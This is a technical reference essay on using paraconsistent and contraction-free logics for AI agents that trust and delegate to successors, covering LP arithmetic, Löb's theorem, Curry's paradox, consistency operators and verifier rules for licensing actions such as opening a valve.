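In *Incompleteness and inconsistency*, Shapiro (2002) combines Priest's semantics with Peano arithmetic and a truth predicate, and calls the result PA★. According to Shapiro, PA★ proves its own soundness and its own Gödel sentence, which is equivalent to "no number codes a proof of this sentence". Some number g codes the proof, and a computation confirms it. But the Gödel sentence covers every number, so g does not code the proof. Shapiro argues that anyone who accepts PA★ must therefore accept that a claim about a finite list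 of symbols is both true and false. He considers this "a bitter pill" for a dialetheist, someone who holds that some contradictions are true. In *Inconsistency and Incompleteness, Revisited*, Shapiro (2019) concedes errors in the original presentation, which came to light through discussion with Priest and work by Hartry Field. He tentatively concludes that a complete arithmetic which a dialetheist would find plausible is harder to get than it looks. Exactly what PA★ can prove is therefore less certain than the 2002 paper suggests.

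A simpler kind of arithmetic produces the same glut for ordinary proofs. Tedder studies "collapse models", which merge some of the natural numbers and give each merged number every property that any of its members had. If all the numbers from some threshold upward are merged into one, every truth about the ordinary numbers remains at least true. "The threshold equals the threshold plus one" becomes a glut, while 0 = 1 remains only false.

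Suppose the successor finds a genuine proof of b → G, and every proof of that sentence has a code number above the threshold. Some numbers above the threshold code such proofs and others don't, so the merged number both codes one and doesn't. No smaller number codes one, so "b → G is provable" and "b → G is not provable" are both true. Tedder doesn't discuss agents, and this application is this reference's own. The successor has done exactly what the parent wanted, but D3 is still of no use. With a higher threshold, this argument would not apply to short proofs. Tedder mentions Priest's claim that arithmetic really is inconsistent, though only after some finite point.

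### Which line of Löb's proof fails

In 2015, a draft called *Tiling Agents*, posted on a forum, proposed an agent that reasons in an LP-based arithmetic. One commenter asked which step in the proof of Löb's theorem fails there, since the proof uses modus ponens many times. The draft's author replied that some step had to fail, because the system has its truth schema and doesn't prove everything, but found this answer unsatisfactory and offered two guesses.

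LP's own conditional satisfies the law "if A and (A → B), then B", because LP keeps the classical laws, but the rule that infers B from A and A → B fails. The first guess was that the law fails, which would be right for a conditional that detaches. The second guess, which the author thought more likely, was that the self-referential sentence might be missing. However, the theories Priest describes prove all the ordinary truths of arithmetic, including the equivalence that defines this sentence.

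Priest blames modus ponens. The fifteen lines set out earlier use it three times. They also use chaining three times, and chaining fails in LP for the same reason modus ponens does. If X is true, Y is a glut and Z is plainly false, then X → Y and Y → Z are both at least true, but X → Z isn't.

| Line | Step | LP allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | detachment | unless line 3 is a glut |
| 6 | chaining | unless □(□P → A) is a glut |
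| 8 | chaining | unless □□P is a glut |
| 9 | contraction | always |
| 11 | chaining | unless □A is a glut |
| 13 | detachment | unless □P → A is a glut |
| 15 | detachment | unless □P is a glut |

One assignment of values narrows the failure to a single line. Let P, □P and □□P be gluts, let A and □A be plainly false, and let the other statements of provability be plainly true. Every line from 1 to 14 is then at least true. At line 15, the proof has "if P is provable, then A" and "P is provable", and A is false. So the answer to the commenter is that the last detachment can fail even when everything before it holds. (This assignment treats the boxed sentences as independent of one another. It shows which lines LP can reject, and a particular arithmetic may reject others as well.)

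Distribution also loses its usual support. It amounts to the claim that the theorems are closed under detachment, which is false for an inconsistent LP theory that doesn't prove everything. If the theory proves both A and ¬A, it proves A → B for every B, including any B it can't prove.

Löb proved his theorem to settle a question from Leon Henkin, who asked whether a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is provable" is provable. It is provable in classical arithmetic, but according to Inference, nobody knows whether it is provable in these inconsistent arithmetics.

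### Adding a conditional that detaches

The obvious repair is to add a new conditional, ⇒, and stipulate that it detaches. Beall reports that glut theorists have mostly done this for four decades. The main difficulty is the Curry sentence, which says "if I am true, then everything is true". Let T stand for "the Curry sentence is true" and ⊥ for "everything is true". The truth schema, on which a sentence holds exactly when it is true, makes T equivalent to T ⇒ ⊥.

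1. T ⇒ (T ⇒ ⊥), from one half of the equivalence.
2. T ⇒ ⊥, by contraction.
3. (T ⇒ ⊥) ⇒ T, from the other half.
4. T, by detachment from 2 and 3.
5. ⊥, by detachment from 2 and 4.

If "the tank does not burst" replaces "everything is true", the same five lines prove that the tank is safe. They use neither negation nor explosion. Priest points out that they have the same structure as Löb's proof.

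This argument fails for LP's own conditional. Let T be a glut and ⊥ only false. Then T → ⊥ is also a glut, so the equivalence and lines 1 to 4 hold, but line 5 fails, as line 15 did in Löb's proof. A conditional that both detaches and contracts cannot block the argument this way.

The forum author knew this, and warned that any conditional that contracts would fall to Curry's paradox. Yet the same reply suggests that the conditional of RM3, a three-valued logic that extends LP, could carry the truth schema. The author expected the conditional of LP⊃, another extension, to manage it too, since the two logics can express the same things. The truth tables don't bear this out. With a plainly false antecedent all the conditionals are true, so only six rows matter:

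| A | B | LP: A → B | RM3: A ⇒ B | LP⊃: A ⇒ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | glut | glut | false | glut |
| true | false | false | false | false |
| glut | true | true | true | true |
| glut | glut | glut | glut | glut |
| glut | false | glut | false | false |

In the truth tables for RM3 and LP⊃, B is never plainly false when A and A ⇒ B are both at least true, so both conditionals detach. They also contract, because whenever A ⇒ B is plainly false, A is at least true, and so A ⇒ (A ⇒ B) is plainly false as well.

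The Curry sentence can then take no value. If T is plainly true or a glut, T ⇒ ⊥ is plainly false. If T is plainly false, T ⇒ ⊥ is plainly true. In each case, one direction of the equivalence leads from something at least true to something plainly false, and both tables make such a conditional false. So neither logic can state the truth schema with its own conditional unless everything is true. (The check is this reference's own.)

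The author may have meant something weaker. A language can contain ⇒ and still state the truth schema with LP's old conditional. The Curry sentence is then T ⇒ ⊥, where T is the claim that this sentence is true. It causes no collapse, because T is a glut, T ⇒ ⊥ is plainly false, and they are equivalent under the old conditional. But T then holds while the Curry sentence doesn't, and we can't infer the sentence from T.

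An agent built this way could write its licences as b ⇒ G, and D4 would work. But its self-trust would still use the old conditional, so the agent would fail one step earlier, at D3. Suppose the designer states self-trust with ⇒ instead. The conditionals of RM3 and LP⊃ support detachment, chaining and contraction, so if the fixed point and the derivability conditions also hold for ⇒, Löb's proof goes through and the agent can prove b ⇒ G for every b.

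A detaching conditional that doesn't contract would avoid both proofs, and a later section covers such logics. Priest suspects that many standard results of number theory would be unprovable in them. Beall complains that the known detaching conditionals for glut theories need very complicated semantics, and that one of them often creates a need for another.

### Detachment as a policy

Beall proposes doing without detachment as a law of logic. He starts from Gilbert Harman's distinction between logic, which is about what follows from what, and reasoning, which is about what to accept or reject. From a and a → G, it follows only that either G or the contradiction "a and not a" holds. A sensible person rejects the contradiction and so accepts G. Beall thinks people have been doing this all along when they took themselves to be applying modus ponens. The principle "reject contradictions" has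 exceptions, such as the one glut theorists make for the liar sentence.

He also cites an exact result about how much this policy recovers. In propositional logic, a conclusion follows classically from some premises exactly when LP yields either that conclusion or a contradiction p ∧ ¬p for some simple sentence p in the premises. A verifier could therefore accept a proof of "a → G, or one of these contradictions holds" if every listed contradiction concerns a sentence on a register the designer has approved, such as "the valve opens" or "the pressure is below eight bar". The check would remain mechanical, and the licence would show which sentences are assumed not to be gluts.

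For delegation, the register would have to include sentences such as "the successor proved b → G", which causes one of two problems. (This argument is this reference's own extension of Beall's proposal.) Suppose the arithmetic proves a contradiction about proofs, as Shapiro's PA★ does. Then "the tank does not burst, or that contradiction holds" has a trivial proof, and a verifier with the contradiction on its register accepts it. The verifier would accept a proof of the same form for any other claim. A human reasoner would notice that this contradiction is an exception, but the verifier would need a way to find all the exceptions in advance.

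If instead no such contradiction is provable, the verifier treats every statement about proofs classically, and what it accepts about them is closed under the classical rules. Löb's theorem then applies to "the verifier accepts A" as it did to "A is provable". An agent with self-trust for what its verifier accepts can then license every action.

Beall wouldn't expect contradictions about proofs. Shapiro reports that, for Beall, the truth predicate brings gluts into the language, but none of them are in arithmetic, where classical reasoning remains correct. On this view, "b → G is provable" is never a glut, so an agent that had D3 could safely detach from it. However, an arithmetic with classical reasoning can't have D3. Priest's arithmetics have it, but the agent can't detach from it there.

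### Detachment by default

Priest builds the presumption of consistency into the logic itself. Minimally inconsistent LP, or LPm, considers only assignments that satisfy the premises, and excludes any whose gluts include all of another's plus at least one more. A conclusion follows if it is at least true in all the assignments that remain.

Take the premises "the valve opens" and "if the valve opens, the tank holds". In LP, it doesn't follow that the tank holds, because there might be a glut, with the valve both opening and not opening. LPm disregards that possibility because the premises can be true without any glut, so the conclusion follows. Adding the premise "the valve does not open" makes a glut unavoidable, and the conclusion no longer follows. Greg Restall explains in *On Priest on nonmonotonic and inductive logic* (2016) that an inference valid in LPm can become invalid when inconsistent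 premises are added, which makes the logic nonmonotonic.

LPm can lead the agent from truth to falsehood. From "the tank holds, or the liar sentence is both true and false", with no other premise, LPm concludes that the tank holds. If the liar sentence is a glut, the premise is true even when the tank has burst. LPm no longer draws this conclusion once the premises include enough about truth to imply the glut, so the danger comes from gluts that the agent's axioms don't imply. Priest has replied that it is too much to ask a nonmonotonic logic to preserve truth. *On Priest on Nonmonotonic and Inductive Logic* argues instead that a logic can be both nonmonotonic and truth-preserving. That undercuts Priest's general defence but doesn't make LPm safe. The case for the action rule rested on soundness, so losing it matters more for an agent than for someone drawing everyday conclusions.

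Proofs in LPm are also hard to check. With finitely many simple sentences, a program can list every assignment and pick out those with the fewest gluts, but it can't do this when the axioms include arithmetic. Given an LP proof of "G, or both a and not a", the verifier would also have to establish that the axioms don't force the second alternative. This requires at least that no proof of "a and not a" exists. That is a claim about all possible proofs, so no finite derivation from the axioms can show it, and the verifier has no general method for deciding it. The agent would need a consistency claim about its own axioms, which is very close to what Gödel's second theorem shows it could not prove in the classical case.

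Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens pioneered, treat this as a normal feature of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) gives an example that can easily be adapted to the tank. A flow meter shows that the inlet is not shut, and the controller knows that either the inlet is shut or the relief vent is open, so it concludes that the vent is open. Its other premises are that the shut-off signal went out, that if the signal went out the motor ran, and that if the motor ran the inlet is shut. When the controller reasons from these, it derives that the inlet is shut as well as not shut, and it must withdraw its conclusion about the vent. It does so without any new observation, only because it has worked out more of what it already believed, and it may have acted in the meantime.

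A designer could use a weaker test, in which the verifier accepts a proof if the submitted lines contain no contradiction. A program can run that test, but the suggester would no longer be harmless, because a careless one could get a licence by stopping early and leaving out the lines that would have cancelled it.

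## Proofs of both safety and disaster

An arithmetic based on a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't entail everything, can prove both that an action is safe and that it leads to disaster. *Paraconsistent Tiling Agents (Very Early Draft)* ran into this problem. It was posted on 2 April 2015 under the account name IAFF-User-4, according to the forum's index page, *Tiling Agents*. The draft's arithmetic, PA⋆, uses the logic LP and shares its name with Shapiro's system. The draft claims that PA⋆ proves its own soundness, and its agent takes an action a when it finds a proof of a → G in PA⋆.

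A commenter on the draft pointed out that the soundness theorem needs a number variable. The theorem should state that for every number x, if φ is provable with the numeral for x written in, then φ holds of x. If the successor's possible actions are numbered, x can stand for any of them, as delegation requires.

Suppose the agent has proofs of both a → G and a → ¬G. In classical logic, these are together equivalent to ¬a, "a is not taken", so a sound system proves both only for actions that the agent won't take. In LP, they mean "not a, or G" and "not a, or not G", which are together equivalent to "not a, or both G and not G". If PA⋆ is sound and the agent takes a, then "a is taken" or G is a glut. The original action rule ignores the second proof, so the agent acts.

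The draft offered two tentative remedies. One began, "The agent could, upon realizing the contradiction", and the other had the agent notice when it had proved both conditionals. The commenter objected that nothing in the formalism realises or notices anything. The designer has to write any response to a contradiction into the agent's condition for acting.

### The revised rule

The commenter suggested that the agent should take a only if it can prove

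(a → G) ∧ ¬(a → ¬G).

This is meant to say that a leads to G and doesn't also lead to disaster. The commenter expected trouble because "consistently" is hard to express in a paraconsistent logic. IAFF-User-4 was more hopeful, and replied that the condition only requires a to imply that G is "only true", one of LP's truth values. IAFF-User-4 added that paraconsistent agents should have to meet this condition, since otherwise they would do things they can prove will not achieve G.

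With LP's conditional, the formula doesn't mean what either of them intended. The second half, ¬(a → ¬G), is short for "it is not the case that either a is not taken or G fails". That is just a ∧ G, "a is taken and G holds". The first half adds nothing, because a → G is at least as true as G in every row of the table:

| a | G | a → G | a → ¬G | (a → G) ∧ ¬(a → ¬G) | a ∧ G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
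| true | true | true | false | true | true |
| true | glut | glut | glut | glut | glut |
| true | false | false | true | false | false |
| glut | true | true | glut | glut | glut |
| glut | glut | glut | glut | glut | glut |
| glut | false | glut | true | false | false |
| false | any | true | true | false | false |

The last two columns are identical, so the agent must prove that it will take a before it may take a. (This calculation, and what follows from it, is this reference's own.) The valve controller could know everything about steel and pressure and still not be permitted to act, because facts about the tank don't settle what the controller will do.

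A classical agent could sometimes get out of this circle by using Löb's theorem, the same theorem that blocks delegation. Suppose the controller has proved a → G and can prove from its code that it will take a if a proof of a ∧ G exists, which is □(a ∧ G) → a. Then it can prove □(a ∧ G) → (a ∧ G). By Löb's theorem, it can prove a ∧ G, and it acts. But the last detachment in Löb's proof can fail in LP, so an agent that reasons in PA⋆ can't rely on this route. The designer could add "a is taken" as an axiom, but that would make the decision for the agent.

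The table also shows that the revised rule doesn't rule out disaster. In the second row, the agent plainly takes a and G is a glut. The condition is also a glut, so it is at least true, and a sound system may prove it. The agent may then act even though both G and ¬G hold.

The rule does have one advantage for delegation. If the successor acts only on a proof of b ∧ G, self-trust would take the parent from □(b ∧ G) to b ∧ G, and G follows. The parent no longer needs to detach at D4 or use "b is taken" a second time, but it still needs to detach at D3, which LP doesn't allow. The author replies that self-trust lets the parent prove whatever the child can prove, but this doesn't solve the problem. A parent with the same axioms can do that anyway once it has the child's proof, and delegation means relying on a proof that doesn't exist yet.

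### Saying that a sentence is only true

A cleverer formula wouldn't help. Changing a sentence from only true to a glut may give a compound an extra truth value but never takes one away. This is the property of LP's connectives used earlier to show that no definable conditional detaches. So although IAFF-User-4 was right that "only true" is one of LP's truth values, no formula of LP, however long, is at least true when G has that value and only false when G is a glut.

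A designer could add a new symbol that does the job. A consistency operator, written ∘, makes ∘G plainly true when G is not a glut and plainly false when it is. The agent could then act on proofs of

a → (G ∧ ∘G).

If a is plainly true and the licence is at least true, G must be plainly true. The agent doesn't have to prove that it will act, and disaster is ruled out. The designer would add axioms such as ∘(the tank bursts), which seem safe enough for physical events.

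These axioms are risky because ∘ brings back explosion, since A, ¬A and ∘A together entail everything. Without ∘, LP confines a contradiction to the sentences it concerns. If the designer asserts ∘A for a sentence A that turns out to be a glut, and the system proves both A and ¬A, the agent can prove a licence for every action, just as a classical agent with inconsistent axioms can.

There is a further cost if the language has a truth predicate. Take a sentence S that says "S is not only true", and write T for "S is true". S is then ¬(T ∧ ∘T), and its value depends on the value of T:

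| T ("S is true") | S |
|---|---|
| true | false |
| glut | true |
| false | true |

If S and "S is true" must always have the same value, no row is possible, so a truth predicate of this kind can't coexist with an unrestricted consistency operator.

The weaker truth schema, stated with LP's own conditional, still holds. In the second row, T is a glut and S is only true, so "S is true if and only if S" is at least true. But the truth predicate now misdescribes S, because "S is only true", written as T ∧ ∘T, is false even though S is only true. The designer also can't infer the negation of S from "S is not true", since "S is not true" holds and the negation of S doesn't. An agent whose goal is that all its successor's certificates are only true would therefore be checking the wrong condition.

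The RM3 conditional, which came up in the same forum thread, already has this power. If a is plainly true and G is a glut, a ⇒ G is plainly false, so an RM3 licence for a plainly true action excludes disaster. But then "0 = 0 ⇒ A" means that A is only true, provided that 0 = 0 is not itself a glut. The sentence "it is not the case that 0 = 0 ⇒ this sentence is true" therefore has the same table as S, with the same results.

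The designer could forbid ∘ in front of any sentence that mentions truth. S then can't be written, and the valve controller loses nothing, because its goal is about a tank. This seems the most sensible way to use a consistency operator. It is harder to decide whether ∘ may be applied to statements about proofs, and the answer depends on whether those statements can be gluts.

### Checking for disaster from outside

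The designer could also leave the object language unchanged and put the extra condition in the verifier, which would accept a if there is a proof of a → G and no proof of a → ¬G. This rule is stated outside the system, so it doesn't need a formula of LP that means "only true".

Carrara and Martino (2020) explain in *A Note on Gödel, Priest and Naïve Proof* that Priest, like Field, uses rejection to rule out acceptance, because for a dialetheist asserting ¬A doesn't rule out A. Under the outside rule, the verifier must accept a → G and reject a → ¬G.

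The verifier can confirm the first half by checking the proof it has been handed. The second half meets the same difficulty as LPm: it is a claim about all possible proofs, so no search can confirm it. A verifier that stops after a fixed time can report only that no short proof of disaster exists, and the shortest one may be long. (Acting on whichever of the two proofs comes first is a different idea, which belongs with altered notions of proof.)

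This half of the rule would have almost no effect in a consistent classical system, where it refuses only actions that the agent can prove it won't take. It has a real effect in an LP arithmetic, and the verifier would need better grounds for rejecting a → ¬G than an unsuccessful search.

Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic, proposed in 1977, gives a natural way to organise the verifier's findings. Belnap imagined a computer that collects reports from several informants. For each sentence, the computer records separately whether anyone has said it is true and whether anyone has said it is false. The four possible entries are told true only, told false only, told both, and told neither. The verifier could keep the same kind of record for each action, noting whether it has found a proof of a → G and whether it has found a proof of a → ¬G. It would act only when it had found the first proof and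 not the second.

The four entries describe the verifier's records, not the tank. An entry of "both" means that the two proofs are on file, and nobody has to believe that the tank has both burst and held. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction between paraconsistent logic and dialetheism, and cites work by Walter Carnielli and Abilio Rodrigues that interprets paraconsistent logics without accepting any contradictions as true. But an entry of "safety only" today may become "both" tomorrow, after the valve has opened.

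Numerical versions of this approach replace the two boxes with two scores, one for the evidence in favour of a sentence and one for the evidence against it. The scores needn't add up to one. A claim with 0.9 in favour and 0.8 against is disputed, while a claim with 0.1 in favour and 0 against has little evidence either way, but subtracting the scores gives 0.1 for both. An agent could require a high first score and a low second one. This may well be a good rule for fallible evidence, but the agent would no longer be acting only on proof, because a proof in a sound system was supposed to leave no room for a score between zero and one.

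### Arithmetic with merged numbers

Looking at inconsistent arithmetics makes the second half of the outside rule seem more manageable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* traces them to Robert Meyer in 1976, who merged the whole numbers into two, one for all the even numbers and one for all the odd ones. As in the collapse models that Tedder studies, a merged number has every property of its members, so 0 = 2 is a glut. It is true because 0 and 2 have become the same number, and false because the merged number has members that differ from each other.

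Merging all the numbers from 3 upward gives a model with four numbers: 0, 1, 2 and one more that stands for 3, 4, 5 and so on. The two models disagree about which sentences are gluts:

| Sentence | Evens merged, odds merged | Everything from 3 up merged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | glut | true |
| 0 = 1 | false | false |
| 0 = 2 | glut | false |
| 1 + 1 = 2 | glut | true |
| 1 + 2 = 3 | glut | glut |
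| 2 + 2 = 5 | false | glut |
| some number is its own successor | false | glut |

In the first model, every correct equation is a glut, even 0 = 0. In the second, small sums behave normally, and contradictions start at 3. Priest later classified the finite models of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeff Paris and N. Pathmanathan corrected a mistake in his classification in 2006.

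Meyer used his two-number model to show that R# can't prove 0 = 1. R# is an arithmetic based on a relevant logic, which requires a connection between the premises and the conclusion of a conditional. All its theorems are at least true in the model, and 0 = 1 isn't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this shows by elementary means that any contradictions R# might contain can't affect a numerical calculation. An LP arithmetic can have finite models, unlike a classical arithmetic, which proves that every number is followed by a new one. A program can work out the value of any sentence in a finite model by going through the cases.

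This suggests a better version of the outside rule, which is again this reference's own. The suggester submits a proof of a → G and a finite model in which all the agent's axioms are at least true and a → ¬G is plainly false. The verifier checks both. If the model passes, no proof of a → ¬G exists, since anything provable from the axioms would be at least true in the model. This confirms the second half of the rule without an endless search.

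For the valve controller, such a model would make "the valve opens" and "the tank holds" both plainly true. The model needn't describe what will happen, so the controller doesn't have to prove beforehand that it will open the valve. If there are infinitely many axioms about truth or provability, showing that they all hold in the model would take a general argument. Some unprovable sentences may also have no finite model that shows they are unprovable. Still, the test is mechanical, and a careless suggester can't cheat it.

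Passing the test shows only that the agent's axioms don't prove disaster. If the axioms leave some gluts unproved, G may still be one of them. A parent also can't easily use the test in a delegation argument. The parent would have to show that whenever the successor's proof and model pass, G holds and ¬G doesn't, and LP has no formula for that conclusion.

Some theories need no separate model. If the axioms prove exactly what is at least true in one finite model, the theory is complete and a program can decide every question about it. *Inconsistency and Incompleteness, Revisited* reports that Priest has long seen this possibility as an attraction of dialetheism. For such a theory, the verifier computes the values of a → G and a → ¬G. But a → ¬G is unprovable only if a and G are both plainly true in the model, so the theory must already settle that the agent will take a. This is the same defect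 the revised rule had, though a glut no longer passes the check.

### When a proof is also not a proof

All the outside rules assume that a proof either exists or doesn't. That assumption can't hold for proofs within an arithmetic that has self-trust for every sentence. Let γ be a sentence of the form ¬□γ, "γ is not provable". LP's version of self-trust for γ is "γ is not provable, or γ". Both halves of this disjunction are equivalent to γ, so the system proves γ. By necessitation it also proves □γ, which contradicts γ.

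This is a compressed form of Priest's argument about informal proof. Carrara and Martino reconstruct that argument, supposing that an ideal reasoner uses dialetheic logic and that an arithmetical formula captures exactly what the reasoner can prove. They conclude that either the reasoner can't recognise that everything satisfying the formula is true, or the formula's Gödel sentence is both true and false. An agent with self-trust recognises that everything satisfying the formula is true, so the second case applies to it.

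IAFF-User-4's claim that almost everything of interest in PA⋆ is consistent may hold for tanks and valves, but a delegating agent is concerned with proofs, and γ is about proofs. If the agent's designer had assumed that provability is consistent and added ∘□γ, the contradiction would make every statement provable and so license every action.

Shapiro's objection to PA★ applies here. The number g that codes the proof of γ both does and doesn't code a proof of γ. Shapiro argued in 2002 that the inconsistency then extends to theories that don't involve truth or self-trust. For any number n, ordinary arithmetic proves that n codes a proof of γ if n does, and proves that n doesn't if n doesn't. A dialetheist who accepts both claims about g therefore has to accept that ordinary arithmetic proves both and is inconsistent. He found that the same argument applies even to Robinson's arithmetic.

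Such cases can arise even with short proofs, although Priest places the inconsistency of arithmetic beyond some finite point. If self-trust is an axiom schema, the proof of γ takes only a few lines, though its code number g may be enormous, as code numbers usually are. In a model that merges all the numbers from some threshold upward, "g codes a proof of γ" can be a glut only if checking g involves numbers at or above the threshold. (This argument is this reference's own.) A verifier could avoid gluts by accepting only proofs whose checks stay below the threshold, but it would then have to reject some very short proofs.

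Priest responded to Shapiro in the 2006 edition of his book *In Contradiction*, which has a chapter on inconsistent arithmetic. A possible way out, which Shapiro had raised himself, would be to deny that the arithmetical statement "g codes a proof" is tied to whether there really is a proof. Shapiro reports in *Inconsistency and Incompleteness, Revisited* that Priest seemed to reject this option and keep the usual tight connection. Priest accepts the consequence instead. *Dialetheias and Numbers Distinct from Themselves* (Petersen 2023) reports Priest's view that a proof can be distinct from itself in the same way that a number can. In the four-number model above, 3 is distinct from itself in this sense because it is also 4. Priest didn't name an actual number with this property, and Petersen sets out to supply one.

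Carrara and Martino think a dialetheist can and should reject contradictions in arithmetic. The simplest arithmetical sentences get their values from computations, and a computation yields a single value, so none of these sentences is a glut. More complex sentences are built from them, so they aren't gluts either. Priest could answer that "this computation yields a single value" is itself a statement of arithmetic, and so might be a glut too. That reply is coherent, but it is little help to someone building the verifier, because when the program runs on g, it either opens the valve or leaves it shut.

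If the agent's theory keeps the tight connection, it implies that the verifier both accepts g and doesn't accept it. If acceptance opens the valve, the theory also implies that the valve both opens and doesn't open, although the actual valve will do only one or the other. "The valve opens" is then a glut in the theory, so the agent can no longer safely detach from its licence to open the valve.

Cutting the connection keeps the verifier's behaviour free of contradiction, but it damages the delegation argument. The parent learns what the successor's verifier will accept by reading the successor's code. But the parent's self-trust applies to an arithmetical formula, "some number codes a proof of b → G". If that formula need not match what the verifier accepts, trusting the formula gives the parent no reason to trust the successor's actions.

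Carrara and Martino recommend rejecting all arithmetical gluts. This avoids both difficulties, and the verifier's answers then mean what they appear to mean. But the system can't keep self-trust for every sentence, because self-trust for γ was enough to produce a glut about a proof a few lines long.

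## Logics that limit how assumptions are reused and proofs are joined

Substructural logics restrict how an argument may use its assumptions, whatever those assumptions say, whereas K3 and LP change the values a sentence can take. Two of these restrictions matter for the agent. Below, "X, Y ⊢ Z" means Z follows from the assumptions X and Y.

Contraction allows the step from the second line to the third here:

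1. "The valve opens" ⊢ "the pressure falls", and "the valve opens" ⊢ "the alarm sounds".
2. "The valve opens", "the valve opens" ⊢ "the pressure falls and the alarm sounds".
3. "The valve opens" ⊢ "the pressure falls and the alarm sounds".

Cut allows the step from the first two lines to the third here:

1. "The valve opens" ⊢ "the pressure falls".
2. "The pressure falls" ⊢ "the tank holds".
3. "The valve opens" ⊢ "the tank holds".

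Without contraction the first argument stops at its second line. Without cut the second argument leaves two correct results that nobody may put together.

A logic without contraction is affine if it still allows assumptions to go unused. Linear logic also requires every assumption to be used. In these logics, "A and B" can mean having both at once or having whichever one you choose. The first sense, written A ⊗ B, is the one that matters below.

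Logicians first gave up contraction to avoid paradoxes such as Curry's, whose derivation requires it. V. N. Grishin showed in 1974 that the principle behind Russell's paradox, that every condition defines a set, is consistent in a contraction-free logic. Greg Restall noticed in the early 1990s that contraction-free arithmetic might also avoid Löb's theorem, as Ghosh (2024) recounts in *An Exploration of Contraction Free Arithmetic*.

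### How much reuse Gödel's argument needs

Beklemishev and Shamkanov set out to find what Gödel's second theorem assumes about logic. They start with a bare relation of "follows from" and no connectives, not even negation. Since "not A" may be unavailable, they use two operators: □x for "x is provable" and ⊠x for "x is refutable". ⊥ is a standard contradiction and ⊤ a standard theorem such as 0 = 0, so ⊠⊤ says that the system is inconsistent. They require four conditions:

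| Condition | Content |
|---|---|
| C1 | If y follows from x, then □y follows from □x, and ⊠x follows from ⊠y |
| C2 | The system proves ⊠⊥ |
| C3 | If □y and ⊠y both follow from x, then ⊠⊤ follows from x |
| C4 | □⊠x follows from ⊠x |

They also need a sentence p equivalent to ⊠p, "this sentence is refutable". The idea comes from Robert Jeroslow. The proof is then short.

1. From ⊠p follows □⊠p, by C4, and therefore □p, by C1.
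2. So both □p and ⊠p follow from ⊠p, and by C3 so does ⊠⊤.
3. Since p is equivalent to ⊠p, ⊠⊤ follows from p.
4. Suppose the system refutes ⊠⊤, which amounts to proving its own consistency. Then it refutes p. By C1 and C2 it proves ⊠p, and so p, and it is inconsistent.

The second line implicitly uses contraction, because it uses ⊠p twice, once to derive □p and once as itself. In a logic with a conditional, ⊠p is □¬p, which begins with a box. The proof applies C3 to nothing else, so Gödel's theorem would still hold in a logic that forbade all other reuse.

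### A toy system that escapes

To show that this remaining contraction is needed, Beklemishev and Shamkanov built a system S without it. S is a modal logic, a logic of sentences with a box, and it satisfies Löb's three derivability conditions. A built-in operator supplies self-referential sentences, as long as the self-reference occurs under a box. The main technical result is that any proof in S that uses a lemma (a step called cut) can be rewritten without one. The rewriting makes proofs smaller because nothing is duplicated. This makes unprovability easy to check, since a proof without lemmas can end in only a few ways.

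S doesn't prove Gödel's theorem as stated inside the system, which is "if it is provable that no contradiction is provable, then a contradiction is provable". Löb's theorem fails too. Let H be a sentence equivalent to □H, the kind Henkin asked about. S proves □H → H but not H. S has infinitely many such sentences, no two of them equivalent.

Beklemishev and Shamkanov call S a toy. It has no numbers, its self-reference is stipulated, and nothing ties the box to actual proofs. It also does not prove its own consistency, although Ghosh writes in his introduction that it does. S therefore refutes only the internal version of Gödel's theorem. Beklemishev and Shamkanov expected a richer system to refute the ordinary version, but did not confirm this.

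An easy way to get such a system, which is this reference's own, is to add self-trust, □A → A, to S for every A. The result is consistent because □A can be read as A itself. Self-trust then becomes "if A then A", and every other rule of S becomes a rule of contraction-free logic with self-referential sentences. That logic is consistent because no lemma-free proof ends in a contradiction, and the argument that cut adds nothing still works, since it relies only on proofs getting smaller. *Peano Arithmetic and μMALL* (2023) mentions a closely related variant of linear logic that is consistent with self-referential sentences but becomes inconsistent once contraction is added.

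So self-trust for every sentence can coexist with all three derivability conditions. But those conditions are weak, since the box in this example satisfies them without meaning anything. An agent needs a box that represents its verifier's proofs, which requires arithmetic.

### Arithmetic restores some of the reuse

Ghosh shows that adding the usual induction axiom to a contraction-free arithmetic brings back contraction for all sentences, and with it Peano arithmetic. By this axiom, if a property holds of 0 and always passes from x to x + 1, then it holds of every number. For any sentence B, let A(x) be trivially true when x is 0, B when x is 1, and B ⊗ B when x is 2. One assumption of B is enough to get from A(x) to A(x + 1) for any single x. The axiom lets a proof take this step for every x, so one assumption of B leads to A(2), which is B ⊗ B. *Information Propagation and Contraction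 in Functional Interpretations* (2026) likewise finds that the usual axiom allows its assumptions to be reused.

Ghosh's system, CFA, therefore has induction only as a *rule*, which lets the system add the conclusion once it has proved both premises outright. With this restriction, the functions that CFA can prove to be defined for every input are exactly the primitive recursive ones, roughly those a program can compute using loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Peano arithmetic can also prove that some faster-growing functions are defined for every input.

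Even so, CFA proves contraction for many sentences. A bounded sentence, whose quantifiers range only up to a stated limit, can be settled by a finite check, and CFA proves that every such sentence is true or false. Ghosh derives from this that bounded sentences can be reused. Sentences of the form "there is a number x such that B(x)", with B bounded, can also be reused as assumptions:

1. B(x) ⊢ B(x) ⊗ B(x), because B(x) is bounded.
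2. Each copy of B(x) gives "some number satisfies B", so B(x) yields that sentence twice.
3. So "some number satisfies B" yields itself twice.

"A is provable" has this form, because it means that some number codes a proof of A. This supports a remark in the 2016 paper that an affine version of Peano arithmetic studied by Shamkanov still allows contraction for □-sentences. According to that paper, Gödel's second theorem therefore still applies to this version, and convincing examples of mathematical theories that escape the theorem are still missing.

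The abstract of a talk by Beklemishev (2016) describes Gödel's theorem as established for a Peano arithmetic without contraction. But eight years later Ghosh, whose thesis both men supervised, still listed the theorem for CFA as future work, with the self-reference lemma and the derivability conditions left to check. He expected them to hold, and it would be surprising if they didn't, but CFA is not yet a proven counterexample to the hope that Restall raised.

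### Using "the successor takes b" twice

The rest of this discussion of contraction is this reference's own analysis. In a contraction-free logic, D2 and self-trust get the parent as far as

b, b ⊢ G,

where b is "the successor takes b". To finish the delegation argument, the parent needs b ⊢ G. So the designer must decide whether to allow contraction for action sentences.

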